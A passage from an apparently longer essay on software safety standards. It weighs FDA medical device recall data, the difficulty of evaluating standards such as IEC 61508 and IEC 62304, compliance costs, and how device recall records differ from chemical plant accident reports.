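The percentages do not form a trend, because the sources count different things. If software caused the same proportion of computer-related recalls in 2011 as in the whole six-year period, the method of Alemzadeh and colleagues gives about 17% for that year, compared with the FDA's 24%. Chen and colleagues use the cause recorded in the database, which is "other", "unknown" or "under investigation" for about a quarter of their recalls. They also do not describe merging multiple records of the same recall, a step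 that reduced the number by 60% in the earlier study.

The recorded causes are also a poor guide to how often software changes lead to recalls. Only 283 (8%) of the 3,715 software recalls are recorded under the FDA's two categories for software changes. In the FDA's own study of recalls from the 1990s, changes after release accounted for 79% of software recalls. It is more likely that the people filling in the form file most faulty updates under "software design" than that software makers have become ten times better at changing their products.

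Medical device recalls overall are becoming more serious. According to Sedgwick (2025), class I recalls grew from 7.7% of the total in 2022 to 10.8% in 2024. Craven (2026), in *MedCon*, reports the FDA's Anne Reid as saying that the number of class I recalls rose by 232% between 2020 and 2025, for varying reasons. Both figures combine software with other causes.

RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a study that looked for predictors of recalls among 193 high-risk treatment devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. Most features of the devices, their supporting studies and the FDA's review had no significant connection with later recalls.

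*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional FDA-approved change per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of a recall. This is consistent with changes introducing faults even when the agency reviews them, but devices that already have problems also need more changes. Software design caused 21 of the study's 193 recalls, and only two of the 43 class I recalls.

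### Testing the standards themselves

To study whether a standard works, researchers have to determine which projects followed it. Shari Lawrence Pfleeger, Norman Fenton and Stella Page found this difficult in *Evaluating Software Engineering Standards* (1994). Software standards mostly prescribe activities and documents, whereas standards in other branches of engineering mostly set measurable properties of the finished product. Many requirements in software standards are also too vague for an assessor to check objectively.

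The criticism still fits parts of the current standards:

| Requirement | What an assessor can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests execute every statement (IEC 61508) | The percentage that a tool reports | Whether the tester expected the right results |
| Each unit has acceptance criteria (IEC 62304) | Whether the criteria exist | Whether they are strict enough |
| Staff are competent (IEC 61511) | Certificates and years of experience | Whether this engineer can analyse this tank |

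Disagreement between assessors would also make a real benefit look smaller. Suppose that following a standard halves the number of defects, from ten per project to five, and that assessors misclassify 30% of the projects. If both groups are equally large, projects labelled "compliant" have 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 defects on average and the others have 8.5. The standard then appears to reduce defects by 24% instead of 50%.

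Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA argue in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015) that an industry that relies on a standard without knowing whether it works is already conducting an experiment. Because nobody collects the data, they say, the experiment is unplanned and the industry learns nothing from it. The paper grew out of a workshop on how researchers could assess safety standards in practice.

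An experiment on the tank's trip is feasible. Many small teams would program the trip from TANK-01, half with the techniques that IEC 61508 lists for SIL 2 and half with whatever methods they liked. The researchers would then run every program against the same simulated demands. If 40% of the teams without the techniques made a dangerous error and 20% of the others did, the researchers would need about 80 teams in each half to detect the difference. With two engineers per team working for a week, the experiment would take 320 engineer-weeks, or about seven years of one person's work.

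That is expensive for a university but a small expense for an industry that applies the standard every day. The experiment would not test hazard analysis or specification, because every team would receive the same finished requirements. A cheaper study could give the same project documents to ten assessors working separately and measure how often they reach the same verdict.

### Paper compliance and the cost of the rules

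Critics object that the rules reward documents more than engineering. According to the summary of a research seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, guidelines require traceability partly as direct evidence that a team has dealt with specific hazards and partly as an indirect sign of good practice. Traceability loses its value as an indirect sign when teams produce it only to meet the requirement. Mader and colleagues concluded that the traceability information manufacturers submit is often so weak that it casts doubt on the product instead of creating confidence.

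The rules can also strain cooperation inside a company. Granlund and colleagues describe programmers who feel that regulatory staff slow them down, while the regulatory staff consider the programmers undisciplined. If the two groups barely talk, the people who write the risk file may not know how the device works.

Another complaint is that the rules delay improvements. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes the "Big Freeze", in which the cost and effort of certification make a product hard to change afterwards. A pump maker may keep an old blockage alarm because a better one would need a new 510(k). Hospitals then go on using the less helpful alarm, and recall statistics do not capture this loss.

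Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite a survey on the EU's device rules by DIHK, the umbrella organisation of German chambers of commerce, and the industry groups MedicalMountains and SPECTARIS. Certification costs were the most common reason for discontinuing products in the EU, named by 91% of respondents.

The figure is plausible, because certification costs about the same no matter how many devices a company sells. If it costs 300,000 euros over five years, a manufacturer that sells 10,000 pumps a year pays 6 euros per pump, while one that sells 100 special pumps a year, perhaps for premature babies, pays 600 euros per pump.

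But the organisations behind the survey represent companies that would benefit from lighter rules. The percentage also does not show how many products disappeared or whether hospitals had good replacements. A withdrawn product may have been unsafe, or its manufacturer may have been unable to prove that it was safe. To judge the effect on patients, researchers would have to track what hospitals used instead.

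Some of the cost comes from duplication. According to Sedgwick, the FDA expected that aligning its quality rules with the ISO standard would save the device industry up to $554 million a year. This is the agency's forecast for its own regulation, but it suggests that regulators can reduce the burden without dropping any safety work.

### The defenders' case

Defenders reply that the rules force companies to do things they have skipped in the past. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer had relied on software for protection that separate circuits provided in an earlier model, and had left software errors out of its safety analysis. Under ISO 14971 and IEC 62304, a manufacturer has to include software in the analysis, and a notified body would check that it had done so.

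The recall data give this argument some support. Alemzadeh and colleagues concluded from their examples that companies had designed many of the recalled devices without identifying the safety problem, or with protective mechanisms that did not work properly. Wallace and Kuhn analysed earlier recalls for software faults and drew lessons about the value of generally accepted quality practices and the need for formal requirements.

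Studies of recalled devices can show that a practice might have caught a fault, but not how often it catches faults, because researchers choose the practice after they know what went wrong. The companies that made the devices were already subject to FDA rules, so they either did not do their own analyses or missed the problem in them.

An article in 24x7 describes recalls as "predictable consequences of traceability breakdowns". Testing this would require comparing the records of recalled devices with those of devices that were never recalled. Almost all the FDA submissions that researchers have examined had serious gaps in their traceability links, so most recalled devices would have such gaps even if the gaps did not cause the recalls.

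The case for tracking faults after release is stronger. In 96% of recalls, manufacturers could not have found the problem without some way of collecting complaints and test results, which the rules require. Many of these companies would probably collect complaints anyway, but the warning letter to the blanket maker shows that some do not. In the BD Alaris case, missing records kept a finished correction out of hospitals, which is evidence that change control has a practical use.

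Independent review depends on having enough reviewers. FDA officials told GAO that staff shortages often prevent them from reading manufacturers' progress reports on recalls or visiting hospitals to check that a recall has worked. A federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the agency's attempt to hire three more recall staff. Craven reports that the FDA was hiring again in April 2026.

Rules also cannot make a company act on the hazards it finds. Shell had identified the danger of backflow in its Monaca furnaces years before one exploded.

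### Recalls for devices, accident reports for plants

The evidence on medical devices and chemical plants differs because companies in the two industries have to report different things.

| | Medical devices | Chemical plants |
|---|---|---|
| Main public record | Recalls and reports of adverse events | Reports on selected accidents |
| What puts a case on record | A fault, even if it has hurt nobody | Usually a serious accident |
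| What is usually missing | The number of devices in use; how the maker developed the software | The number of trips installed; trips that worked; errors that engineers found in tests |

Researchers can count thousands of device recalls and see which parts fail, but the entry for each recall is often only a few sentences long. Plant investigators may write a hundred pages about one explosion and explain how several safeguards failed together. However, they study few accidents and choose them for their severity or lessons, as HSE did with its 34 incidents, so researchers cannot calculate a failure rate from the reports.

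The difference also affects what each industry can learn about software. A pump maker that finds the 16-bit error in its own laboratory after release has to correct the pumps and report the error, and competitors can read the recall notice. An engineer who finds during a factory test that a trip has the wrong level range corrects the range, and nobody outside the project hears of it.

Those test records may be the best unused evidence on plant software. If 200 plants each reported 20 safety functions, with the methods the programmers used and every error found in the factory and site tests, researchers would have 4,000 cases to compare without waiting for an accident. They would have to allow for differences in testing, because better testers find more errors. Companies would worry about lawsuits, so a regulator or an insurer would probably have to collect the reports and remove the names.
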